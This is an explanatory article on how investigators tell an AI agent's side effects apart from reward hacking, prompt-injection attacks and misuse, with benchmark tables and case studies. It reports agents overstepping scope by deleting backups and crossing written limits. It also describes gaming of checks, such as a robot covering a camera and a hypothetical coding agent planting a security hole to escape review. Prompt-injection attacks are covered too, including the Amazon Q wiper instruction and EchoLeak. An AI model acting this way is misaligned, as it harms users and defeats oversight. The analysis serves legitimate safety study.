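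Their claim doesn't depend on this example. A better one is the robot vacuum cleaner that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust. Hurting her is clearly separate from cleaning the floor, and the robot's false belief is enough to explain it. The burnt-out power line is also a usable example, although the power cut that followed was partly a failure at the agent's assigned task.

### Would the agent have acted differently?

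The narrower definitions suggest asking whether the agent would have acted differently had it known the missing fact. If so, ignorance explains the damage. If not, the investigator should look at what the agent was pursuing.

In the earlier rug example, a robot can take a route of 10 moves, three of them over the rug, or a detour of 14 moves that avoids it. The owner rates the harm at 5 per move over the rug. Three robots with different objectives might all dirty the rug.

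- **The ignorant robot** counts its moves and adds 5 for each one that dirties the rug, but it believes that the box is clean.
- **The indifferent robot** counts only its moves.
- **The gaming robot** counts its moves and adds 5 for each new stain that a camera records. It has discovered that it can cover the camera in two moves.

Now somebody tells each robot that the box is muddy and will stain the rug.

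| Robot | Cost of crossing the rug, before it is told | Cost of crossing the rug, after it is told | Cost of the detour | What it does once it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 10 | 25 | 14 | Takes the detour |
| Indifferent | 10 | 10 | 14 | Crosses the rug |
| Gaming | 12, including covering the camera | 12, including covering the camera | 14 | Covers the camera and crosses the rug |

Only the ignorant robot changes its route. Under the narrower definitions, the dirt it left on the rug was a side effect caused by its ignorance. The other two robots need a different objective.

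Extra knowledge can even make the gaming robot behave worse. Before it discovered that it could cover the camera, it would have compared 25 for crossing the rug with 14 for the detour, taken the detour and left the rug clean. An agent that behaves worse as it learns more about how people check its work is probably gaming those checks.

### The contrast with reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues trace both side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective. An agent causes a side effect because its objective leaves something out, but it games its reward because the objective is a poor measure of what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes might score well without cleaning by disabling its own vision so that it finds no messes, or by covering them with something it cannot see through.

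Investigators should therefore first check whether the agent really completed the task. If the office is clean and a vase is broken, the vase is probably a side effect. If the office is dirty and the robot's records show no mess, reward hacking is more likely. The two can also occur together, for example if the robot covers a spill with somebody's coat.

Checking only whether the agent completed the task can miss an agent that is gaming the penalty. The robot that covers the camera, for example, still delivers the box. An investigator should also check whether anything that reports damage, such as a camera, a log or an automated test, stopped working around the same time.

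Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent whose developers reward it each time they put one of its changes to their software into use. Its goal becomes getting changes accepted, not writing good code. At first it writes efficient code with easy tests that miss subtle problems. Later, when it has more permissions and less supervision, it plants a security hole that lets it release code without oversight. Telling this agent that people want reliable software would not help, because it already knows enough about its reviewers to take shortcuts when they are unlikely to notice.

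### Where the test fails

The test works best for missing facts, and a preference isn't always a fact that an agent can learn. The ignorant robot changed its route because its objective already included the rug. If its designer had forgotten the penalty, nobody could simply tell the robot that its owner minds. Someone would have to change its rewards, and therefore its objective. The indifferent robot would also take the detour after such a change, so the test wouldn't tell the two apart. This is why the definitions differ most on the forgotten penalty. A language-model agent is easier to test because it can read that a colleague needs the drafts.

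A language model, though, can also take information as an instruction. An agent that reads "the owner cares about the rug" may avoid the rug because it takes the sentence as an order, and then drag the muddy box through the curtains. It is better to tell the agent only that the box is muddy and let it work out what follows. If it then protects both the rug and the curtains, that is better evidence that it was trying to do what the owner wanted.

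Some agents are ignorant because they didn't look. An agent that never opens a folder before deleting it will rarely know what was inside, so it may pass the test every time. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned assistant also tries to find out what the person wants. It decides whether to ask by weighing the importance of the decision and its own uncertainty against the annoyance of a question. An investigator should therefore ask how easily the agent could have learned the missing fact and whether it tried.

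The reverse problem is an agent that had the fact and didn't use it. Many agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* made unauthorized changes even though they could see the full contents of the calendar and inbox. Repeating a fact to such an agent may change nothing. The agent then looks indifferent, but it may only have failed to see that the fact mattered. *The Shadow Self* would treat that failure as a malfunction. Under the broad sense of "know" that Shah and colleagues use, it could count as misalignment, because the fact was somewhere in the system. Asking the agent to predict the results before it acts can help to tell this failure from indifference. If it correctly predicts harm that it knows nobody wants and still goes ahead, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

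An agent can also be both ignorant of the harm it will cause and torn between two aims. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server while trying to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner. The paper compares this to the frame problem, because the agent didn't realise that its owner would lose the use of the server too. This suggests ignorance, but the agent was also choosing between obeying its owner and keeping the other person's secret. If it had known what its owner would lose, it might have asked the other person to change their password, which the paper suggests as a milder solution, or it might have decided that the secret was worth the damage. We can't tell from the outcome alone which it would have done.

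### Telling agents what they may do

Experiments on coding agents come close to a large-scale missing-fact test. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do more than a harmless request permits, such as deleting unrelated files or reading saved passwords. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup.

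For 76 of the scenarios, the researchers wrote two versions of the request, identical except that one explicitly stated what the agent was permitted to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three language models.

| Model in Claude Code | Out-of-scope runs with the statement | Out-of-scope runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
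| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the limits in the request clearly made a difference, but that doesn't prove the agents overstepped because they didn't know the limits. Qu and colleagues warn against using such a statement to measure an agent's judgment. Once the request spells out the limits, the agent no longer has to infer them and can simply match its actions to the text. An agent that scores 0.0% by following a written limit might still overstep one that nobody wrote down.

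The size of the effect is also uncertain. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the difference as an upper bound. Their full benchmark of 500 scenarios also varied other features of the task, including the wording of the request and the number of distracting files. The gap between no stated limits and explicit ones shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 in that benchmark, which could easily be chance. With MiniMax-M2.7, 10.1% of runs went out of scope even though the limits were explicit.

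The full benchmark, with about 7,500 runs, found much larger differences between products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The three middle columns give the share of runs that went out of scope. OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other products are more permissive by default. It had the lowest rates with every model and also completed the most tasks, so its caution did not appear to reduce task completion in these runs. The rates may be slightly too high overall. In a sample of 50 runs, the scoring program flagged 25 as out of scope, and human reviewers agreed on 19 of them. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

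Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. If these rates measured the model's goals, they should not depend so heavily on the software around it. Calling the problem a conflict of values seems a stretch if a confirmation prompt can remove most of it, even if one treats the model and product together as the agent and considers some combinations better aligned than others. An investigator who suspects the model should first try it in another product.

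### Crossing limits when a permitted route exists

In other tests, ignorance or necessity is a less convincing excuse. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the most capable of 13 models exceeded their authorization in 43% to 61% of runs. Their benchmark, which they call a stress test, deliberately offers tempting shortcuts, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

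The agents rarely had to cross a limit to complete a task. At least one run succeeded without crossing a limit on 86% of the tasks, and every successful run crossed one on only about 5%. Models that crossed limits less often also tended to complete fewer tasks. Llama 4 Maverick crossed a limit in 3% of runs but succeeded in only 27%, so its low rate is poor evidence of good motives.

Cao and colleagues also had language models judge the first overstep in 600 runs. The judges classed 97% as serving the task, and 85% as serving it with no sign of error. This looks more like agents taking useful shortcuts than making mistakes. The evidence is weak, though, because the judges' agreement was barely above chance on a standard measure and no human checked their verdicts. The tasks also relied on professional norms to set many limits, so an agent could have taken a shortcut without realising it was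 forbidden.

That excuse is harder to make in *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), where the instructions for security-testing tasks stated the limits. Eight models still crossed them in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. But the tasks were impossible to complete within the limits, so Caldwell and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on how often the models would cross them if a permitted route existed. Stating the limits in a formal document instead of a casual message made no significant difference overall.

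More capable models didn't consistently cross limits more often. Without limits, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71%. With limits, Opus crossed them in 30% of runs and Sonnet in 66%. In 46 of the 1,440 runs with limits, an agent obtained the forbidden information but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had gone too far and then look for a permitted route. Those agents could connect the rule to their actions, but only afterwards.

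The tasks resembled hacking contests, so some agents may have suspected a test. Caldwell and colleagues don't know whether such a suspicion would make an agent more careful or more willing to treat the limits as part of a game. Anyone who reruns a task to apply the missing-fact test faces the same uncertainty.

| Test | Did the agent have the limits in writing? | Could it finish within them? | Runs that crossed a limit |
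|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 76 scenarios with the statement | Yes | Yes | 0–4% |
| Qu and colleagues, the same scenarios without it | No | Yes | 16–21% |
| Cao and colleagues, most capable models | Often not | Yes, on most tasks | 43–61% |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Yes | No | 13–66% |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the differences between rows don't measure the effect of either condition. But the conditions in the two middle columns are worth checking in any incident. If the limits weren't written down, the agent may not have known them. If it had no permitted way to do the task, it should have stopped and told the user, and its failure to do so needs explaining. The case for misalignment is strongest when the agent had the limits in writing, could have done the task within them, and correctly predicted that its action would cross them.

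## Telling a side effect from the result of an attack

An agent that crosses a clearly written limit may have been following somebody else's instructions. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction for any assistant that reads it to empty the inbox. If an agent obeys, its log will show a deletion that nobody who built or used the agent wanted, even though the agent may have known that people value their email.

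An *adversarial attack* is an input or alteration intended to make an agent fail or do harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude side effects that "result from intentional adversarial attack" from the scope of their magazine article. But their definition as worded would include the emptied inbox, since the deletion is undesired and additional to the task.

Attacks still need separate treatment because an attacker deliberately looks for whatever the agent's model leaves out, and looks for another gap once a developer has fixed the first. Fixing one gap may therefore only redirect the attack. When a robot accidentally dirties a rug because it has no penalty for doing so, nobody has put the rug in its path to exploit that gap, so adding the penalty can end the problem for good.

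### Three routes to deliberate harm

In an attack on an agent's sensors, someone changes what the agent perceives. They might mark a rug with a pattern that a robot's camera misreads as bare boards. The robot then plans correctly from false information about the floor.

In a *prompt injection* attack, a third party inserts instructions into material an agent processes, to manipulate the agent or harm its user (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). In the paper's example, instructions hidden in an online PDF cause an email assistant to delete the user's messages. Language-model agents are vulnerable to this attack because they receive both their instructions and the material they process as text.

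Shah and colleagues use the term *misuse* when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. If a user orders an agent to wipe a colleague's computer, the damage is not a side effect, because it is what the user asked for. The agent should refuse such a task, whereas an agent facing a prompt injection should ignore the planted text and carry on with the user's task.

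An investigator can therefore start by asking who wanted the harm. In misuse it was the user, in the other two routes a third party, and in an accident nobody.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

N, the probability of a side effect from the formal definition, shows why an attacker changes the risk so much. Write ζ_E for the trajectory the agent follows in environment E, and p(E) for how often E occurs in ordinary use. Then:

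average = Σ p(E) × N(ζ_E, E)

worst case = max N(ζ_E, E)

The sum covers the environments that the agent meets in ordinary use, while the maximum covers those that an attacker can bring about with the access they have. For example, if the attacker can only send emails, the maximum doesn't include environments where the attacker has rearranged the furniture.

Suppose a file-tidying agent misreads one unusual folder name and deletes everything in the folder. The name turns up by chance in 1 run in 10,000. If each deletion costs $20,000 to put right, the expected harm is $2 per run. But anyone who can name a folder can trigger the deletion in every run, which raises the expected harm to $20,000 per run.

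Testing on randomly chosen runs estimates how often an accident happens in ordinary use. If the deletion happens once in every 10,000 runs on average, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 runs and a 95% chance in 30,000. A clean result after 30,000 runs is good evidence that the accident is rare. Shah and colleagues likewise expect standard safety engineering, including testing, to reduce harm drastically when there is no adversary. But a clean result is little evidence about the risk of an attack, because attackers choose folder names deliberately.

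Attackers don't target every run either. If they target a share q of runs, the probability of a deletion is:

(1 − q) × average + q × worst case

With q at 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 0.0011, or $22 per run, which is eleven times the harm from chance alone. Making the folder name ten times rarer in ordinary use would only lower the harm to about $20.20 per run. The tester also can't treat q as fixed, because other attackers are likely to copy an attack that works.

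Repeated attempts also make an attacker more likely to succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, 150 independent attempts would have a 53% chance of at least one success. Competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers often lack these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

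Kurakin and colleagues give a more recent measurement, from November 2026. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker plants text to make an agent take one specific action unrelated to its task. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record some health readings. The attacker was a team of AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

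| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These results come from the strongest attacker, which also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When three weaker models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 attempts. The "worst case" in a test is only the worst result the tester's attacker found, so a tester who had used only those three might have concluded that the model was immune.

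The figures don't directly measure harm. The planted actions were mostly innocuous, and a model might follow a pointless instruction but refuse a destructive one. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models, so a finished product may resist more attacks.

### Two deletions that look alike

The coding agents that deleted the password backup in the test by Qu and colleagues had read nothing that told them to delete it. Similar errors happen outside tests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes and left it unusable.

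The Amazon Q case of July 2025 could have led to a similar situation. Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant, and one version of it runs as an extension to the code editor VS Code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* revealed that a hacker had added an instruction to the extension telling the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources. A user who lost files this way might well have assumed that the assistant had deleted too much while tidying up.

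In fact the planted code changed nothing on customers' systems, because a syntax error kept it from running, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The hacker had got in through an access token with overly broad permissions, and the code went out automatically in version 1.84.0. It could have affected many systems, since SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) put the number of installations at more than 964,000.

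Side effects and attacks need different fixes. An agent that deletes a backup by mistake needs to check what a file contains before removing it. That check would not have stopped an agent that an attacker had ordered to delete everything. AWS responded to such an attack by revoking the token, removing the code and releasing a new version.

The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". That motive may affect how people judge the hacker, but an outsider still planted the instruction on purpose.

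### Evidence that separates them

| Evidence | Suggests the agent's own error | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the instruction | Nothing the agent read called for the harmful action | An email, web page or software update called for it, and neither the user nor the developer wrote that text |
| Activity log | The action follows from the user's request and a mistake about the situation | The agent changes course just after reading outside material |
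| Reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through its next step | It contains a false assumption, such as that a backup is out of date | It repeats or refers to the outside instruction |
| Change history | Earlier versions of the agent do the same thing | The behaviour starts with a change that nobody on the development team can account for |
| Repetition on clean inputs | The damage recurs | The damage stops when the suspicious text is gone |

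The origin of the instruction showed that the Amazon Q incident was an attack rather than a side effect. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) cites public code-change records that date the planted text to July 13. SC Media reports that the release containing it followed on July 17.

Other incidents leave less evidence. Ezell and colleagues warn that a reasoning trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. They also point out that companies keep logs for limited periods (Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days), so an investigator should ask for them early.

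The agent's own account of its work is even weaker evidence. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack usually counted only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary it gives the user. The summary looks complete, so the user could find out what happened only by checking the log.

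Rerunning the task is a powerful way to find what triggered the harm, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Suppose an agent deletes a folder in nine runs out of ten when a certain note is present and in none out of ten when it is absent. The note is almost certainly the trigger, but it may still be innocent. For example, one colleague may have written "clear this out by Friday" to another, and the agent took it as an order. To call the deletion the result of an attack, the investigator also needs to know who wrote the note and why.

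### Mixed cases

Attackers often exploit existing weaknesses. In the *EchoLeak* case, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues trace this to several causes: the email was malicious, the software around the model failed to filter it, and the model either mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them and complied anyway. Public information doesn't show which of these two the model did.

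The leak should be attributed to all of its causes. It would not have happened without the email, and a better filter might have stopped the email from having any effect. Blocking only the sender leaves the weakness open to the next one. When harm has mixed causes, Shah and colleagues expect that combining the remedies for each will be productive.

Sometimes the usual fix for a side effect also stops an attack. Suppose a neighbour knows that a robot has no penalty for dirtying rugs and lays a borrowed rug across its route. The robot dirties the rug both because the neighbour put it there and because the penalty is missing. Adding the penalty prevents this trick as well as accidents of the same kind.

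A natural input can also fool an agent the way an attack would. The robot vacuum cleaner that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust made the kind of error that a sensor attack tries to cause, but nobody had arranged it, so her injury was a side effect. Better recognition might protect against both, though a developer would test for the accident on a sample of ordinary floors and for the attack by searching for the floor most likely to fool the robot.

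Researchers can also run that kind of search on ordinary inputs. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* introduces a program that repeatedly alters a harmless request, using feedback from the agent's runs, until the agent does damage. The requests stay realistic, so the program looks for something close to the worst harm that ordinary inputs can cause. This can show that harm is possible without an attacker, but it doesn't measure how often such harm happens.

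Planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction either. In the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, permitted actions return remarks that make an unauthorized next step look natural, without telling the agent to take it. They class the resulting oversteps as the agent's own, which is reasonable because the remarks represent what an agent would ordinarily find in office data. If an outsider wrote the same remark to lure an agent into a customer database, it would be an attack, and an investigator who searched the log only for commands would miss it.

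### Classifying harm by the operator's intent

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) instead classify harm by the operator's intent. They call harm *intentional* if the operator, who deploys the agent and holds the account it runs on, uses it to cause harm. All harm from a benign operator's agent is *unintentional*, including harm from misread goals and faulty settings. They count harm from prompt injection as unintentional too, because the operator of a hijacked agent didn't want it.

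| Case | Classified by who wanted the harm | Classified by the operator's intent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a backup it takes for rubbish | Side effect | Unintentional |
| Planted text on a web page makes an agent leak data | Attack | Unintentional |
| An operator sets up an agent to run romance scams | Misuse | Intentional |
| A customer talks a company's agent into harming someone | Misuse | Unintentional |

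The last row follows from the definitions, with the company as the operator.

Chocron and colleagues file an attack under "unintentional" because their scheme is meant to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. If an agent floods a website with requests, the site's owner can see the traffic but not whose agent it is. Under their method, an authorised body places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. The company that hosts the agent's language model then searches its logs for the marker within a narrow time window.

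A benign operator has no reason to hide, so a simple string of characters is enough for the marker, whether the agent is faulty or has been hijacked. A malicious operator may rewrite everything the agent reads to remove such strings. The marker then has to be part of the content, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, so that removing it also removes information the agent needs for its task.

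Classifying incidents by the operator's intent is therefore right for someone who needs to find the operator and predict whether they will cooperate. It is a poor guide to what needs fixing, because it groups a misread file name with a planted command. Chocron and colleagues say the label also leaves open whether the operator is responsible, and an operator who gave an agent far more access than it needed may bear some responsibility for a hijacking.

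### How benchmarks keep attacks and accidents apart

Most benchmarks separate side effects from the results of attacks by controlling who supplies the harmful idea. Tests of side effects give the agent a harmless request in an environment with no planted instructions. Tests of prompt injection keep the harmless request and add text from an attacker. *INFUSE* (2026) scores agents with and without the attack, so it also measures drops in task performance that attack success rates miss. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the attacker in only 8.4% of attacked runs, but its task score fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. Tests of misuse make the request itself harmful, as in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones.

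*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) mixes side effects with the results of attacks. All 300 of its requests are harmless. In 159 tasks, the danger comes from the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing site or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, it comes from carrying out the task, for example when an agent forwards a document without noticing that it contains passwords.

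| Benchmark | User's request | Planted instructions | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Harmless | No | An unauthorized change |
| Chen and colleagues | Harmless | No | A specified harm |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Harmless | Yes | The attacker's chosen action, usually with no sign of it in the final message |
| *INFUSE* | Harmless | In half of the comparison | Following the attacker |
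| *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* | Harmful | No | Carrying out the request |
| Ding and colleagues | Harmless | In some tasks | A specified harm |

Similar percentages can measure different things when studies have different designs. Agents in *INFUSE* followed the attacker in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded what the user had authorized in 19.2% of runs. A cleverer attacker could raise the first figure without any change in the agents. The second figure measures how agents handle the tasks people give them, and it depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

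A metric's name can also mislead. Ding and colleagues report an "attack success rate" for all their tasks, including those with no attacker. Claude 4.5 Opus did the specified harm at least once in three tries on 54.7% of the tasks with dangerous surroundings and on 40.4% of the rest. The 40.4% mainly measures harm that the agent caused on its own while carrying out harmless requests.

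## Establishing whether the side effect could have been avoided

After ruling out an attacker, an investigator still has to find out whether the agent could have done its task without the damage, because more training helps only if the agent had a better option.

### The formal test

Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect *avoidable* in an environment E if at least one policy completes the agent's task and never causes the side effect. In symbols, some policy π completes the task with:

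N(ζ, E) = 0 for every trajectory ζ that π can produce

N is the probability of the side effect. If no such policy exists, the side effect is *unavoidable*.

Whether a side effect is avoidable can depend on the environment, the actions available to the agent or the task. In the earlier three-route example, Routes A, B and C take 8, 10 and 12 pushes, with 3, 1 and 0 of them on the rug. The dirt is avoidable because the robot can take Route C. If the owner wants the box moved within 10 pushes, some dirt becomes unavoidable, although the room and the robot are the same. An investigator should therefore use the task as the user set it, because an agent that adds its own deadline can make avoidable damage look necessary.

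Giving an agent extra actions can make an unavoidable side effect avoidable. In one of the simulations by Anand and Saisubramanian, the robot could wrap the box at a cost of one unit, and pushing a wrapped box did no harm. The simulated car in the journal paper could always avoid splashing by slowing down, so the driving problems had no unavoidable side effects.

The requirement of zero probability is strict. In some of the simulations, one push in ten slides to the right. If every route runs along the left edge of the rug for five pushes, the chance of at least one slide onto it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so the dirt counts as unavoidable. It would also count as unavoidable if the chance were one in a million. For harm that depends on chance, it is more useful to ask how low the agent could have made the probability.

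The test also does not depend on what the agent knew. A robot that cannot tell a rug from floorboards has no way to identify Route C, but the dirt is still avoidable because Route C exists.

### How much slack the agent needed

Avoiding harm usually makes the task slower or more expensive. *Slack* is the loss in task performance that the user accepts in order to reduce side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, noted that earlier methods assumed every side effect was avoidable. They proposed an algorithm that finds the smallest slack that removes a side effect completely:

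1. Find the best policy for the task alone and record its expected cost.
2. Forbid every action that causes the side effect.
3. Find the best policy again, using only the remaining actions.
4. Take the difference between the two costs. If step 3 has no solution, the required slack is infinite.

In the three-route example, step 1 gives Route A, which has a cost of 8. Forbidding pushes on the rug leaves only Route C, which has a cost of 12, so the required slack is 4. A smaller slack still helps. The table uses a penalty of 5 for each push on the rug.

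| Slack | Routes within the limit | Route with the least harm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | A | A | 15 |
| From 2 to just under 4 | A and B | B | 5 |
| 4 or more | A, B and C | C | 0 |

The first two units of slack remove 10 units of harm, and the next two remove only 5. The algorithm returns a slack of 4 without checking whether the last improvement is worth the time. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this and let users set a lower slack.

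Suppose someone lays a mat across the end of Route C, so that it too has one push over a rug. No harmless route remains, and the required slack is infinite. But allowing a slack of 2 still cuts the penalty from 15 to 5. A robot that took Route A anyway did 15 units of harm, 10 of which it could have avoided. Finding that some damage was unavoidable therefore doesn't excuse all of it.

In the table, slack is a total for the whole trip, but the planning method in the journal paper applies it at each step. The robot may take an action only if it loses no more than (1 − γ) × slack compared with the best action in that state, where γ is the discount. With the paper's γ of 0.95, a slack of 4 allows a loss of 0.2 per step. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid a single turn that commits the robot to a four-push detour. Anyone who sets a slack should check whether the software applies it to the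 whole trip or to each step.

### Why the task and the harm are ranked

The robot in this method first finds the policies that stay within the slack, then chooses the least harmful of them. This is called a *lexicographic* ordering because a dictionary works the same way, sorting words by their first letter and using the second only to break ties. An alternative is to add the penalty to the task cost and minimise the total.

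Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for ranking the task above the side effect instead of adding the two into one total. They study settings where the task matters more. Time and cleaning bills are in different units, so adding them requires an exchange rate. Finding a good rate takes trial and error, and even then there is no guaranteed limit on how much slower the task will become.

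For example, suppose the only choices are Route A, which takes 8 pushes and has a penalty of 15 for staining the rug, and a clean route of 22 pushes. A robot that adds pushes and penalties gets 23 for Route A and 22 for the clean route, so it takes the clean route, which is nearly three times as long. With a slack of 4, it takes Route A, because the clean route needs 14 more pushes. Some owners would prefer the clean route, but it is easier for an owner to decide how many extra pushes to allow than how many pushes a stain is worth.

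The ranking is dangerous when the harm is severe. If a person were asleep in place of the rug, with a slack of 4 and a harmless route that takes 13 pushes, the robot would take Route B and run into the sleeper because the harmless route is one push over the limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude safety-critical harm for this reason and suggest that avoiding it should then come before doing the task well. But a robot that never moves does no harm, so the robot would also need a requirement to reach the goal or report that it can't.

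### Learning about the harm from feedback

The slack algorithm works only once somebody knows which actions cause harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues used their box-pushing and driving simulations to compare ways for an agent to learn this, with a program simulating the user.

| Feedback | What the agent learns | Result where the harm was avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | How much harm each of those actions does | Large reduction after 500 answers |
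| Strict approval of randomly chosen actions | Which actions do any harm, but not how much | Large reduction after 500 answers |
| Lenient approval of randomly chosen actions | Which actions do severe harm | Mild harm continued |
| Corrections during a run | An acceptable action wherever the user steps in | Fewest answers needed |
| Demonstrations of the whole task | Where the user's choices differ from its own | Harm did not always fall, even with more demonstrations |
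| Exploration in a simulator | The penalty for whatever it tries | Effective after a reasonable number of runs |

Corrections were efficient because each one gave the agent an alternative, but a person has to watch the agent the whole time. Demonstrations are less work for the user, but the agent learns nothing from them about places the user never visits. When several actions are acceptable, demonstrations also mislead the agent, because it treats every action the user didn't choose as harmful. Exploration worked about equally well whether the agent tried random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The agent mostly stayed near its usual route, where it most needed to know about harm.

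To test unavoidable harm, the researchers used box-pushing layouts in which every path to the goal crossed a harmful surface. The algorithm returns an infinite slack for such layouts, so they set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, because problems with avoidable harm had typically needed no more than that. Strict approval worked less well in these layouts because an agent that has to choose between two harms needs to know which is worse, and strict approval marks both as unacceptable.

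The 15% figure suits those grids but is not a general rule. In the three-route example, 15% comes to 1.2 pushes, which is too little even for Route B.

Anand and Saisubramanian let the agent choose in which situations to ask for feedback and what form the feedback should take. The agent groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where its predictions were wrong. It then picks a form of feedback by weighing how much it has learned from each form, how much effort each demands and how likely it is to get an answer. In four simulated problems, this method reduced harm as well as or better than the methods they compared it with.

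The reduction came with a much higher task cost in some environments. Their agents added the penalty to the task cost with equal weights, so no slack limited the increase. In street navigation with unavoidable harm, the average task cost was 36% higher for an agent that had learned about side effects than for one that ignored them (49.2 against 36.1). In a room where the robot could not avoid every vase, it rose by 75%, from 36.0 to 63.0. In box pushing, where the robot could wrap the box, it rose by only 16%. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method doesn't affect the task substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the increases of 36% and 75%.

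### When every route does harm

An agent that finds no harmless way to do its task can stop and ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of a building into *free* ones that a robot may change, *locked* ones that it must leave alone, and unknown ones. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. In the paper's experiments, the robot already has a permitted route and may ask the user one question about a few features to find a faster route. It chooses the question that, in the worst case, falls least short of the best question it could have asked.

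*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts with no route it knows is permitted. The robot keeps asking the user questions until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user.

The order in which a robot asks its questions affects how many it needs. Suppose two routes lead to a switch the robot has to turn off, and both go through the same closed door. One route then crosses a carpet, and the other requires the robot to move a box. The robot estimates a 50% chance that the user will let it open the door, and a 60% chance each for crossing the carpet and moving the box. If it asks about the door first, a "no" rules out both routes, and it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with the carpet and always picks the useful question most likely to get a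 "yes", it needs 2.24.

This approach protects the user from surprises, so it suits severe harm. It works less well when the only harm is a mild stain and the owner, out all day, comes home to find that the robot hasn't moved the box. The basic version also lets the owner only allow or forbid an action entirely, so they can't allow one push on the rug but forbid three. The 2018 paper discusses finer permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes it again before finishing.

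The robot can instead carry on with the least harmful policy. How much this helps depends on how much the routes differ in harm. With the mat across Route C, taking Route B avoids two thirds of the harm. In a room with wall-to-wall carpet, each push does the same damage, so the shortest route is already the least harmful and slack doesn't reduce the harm.

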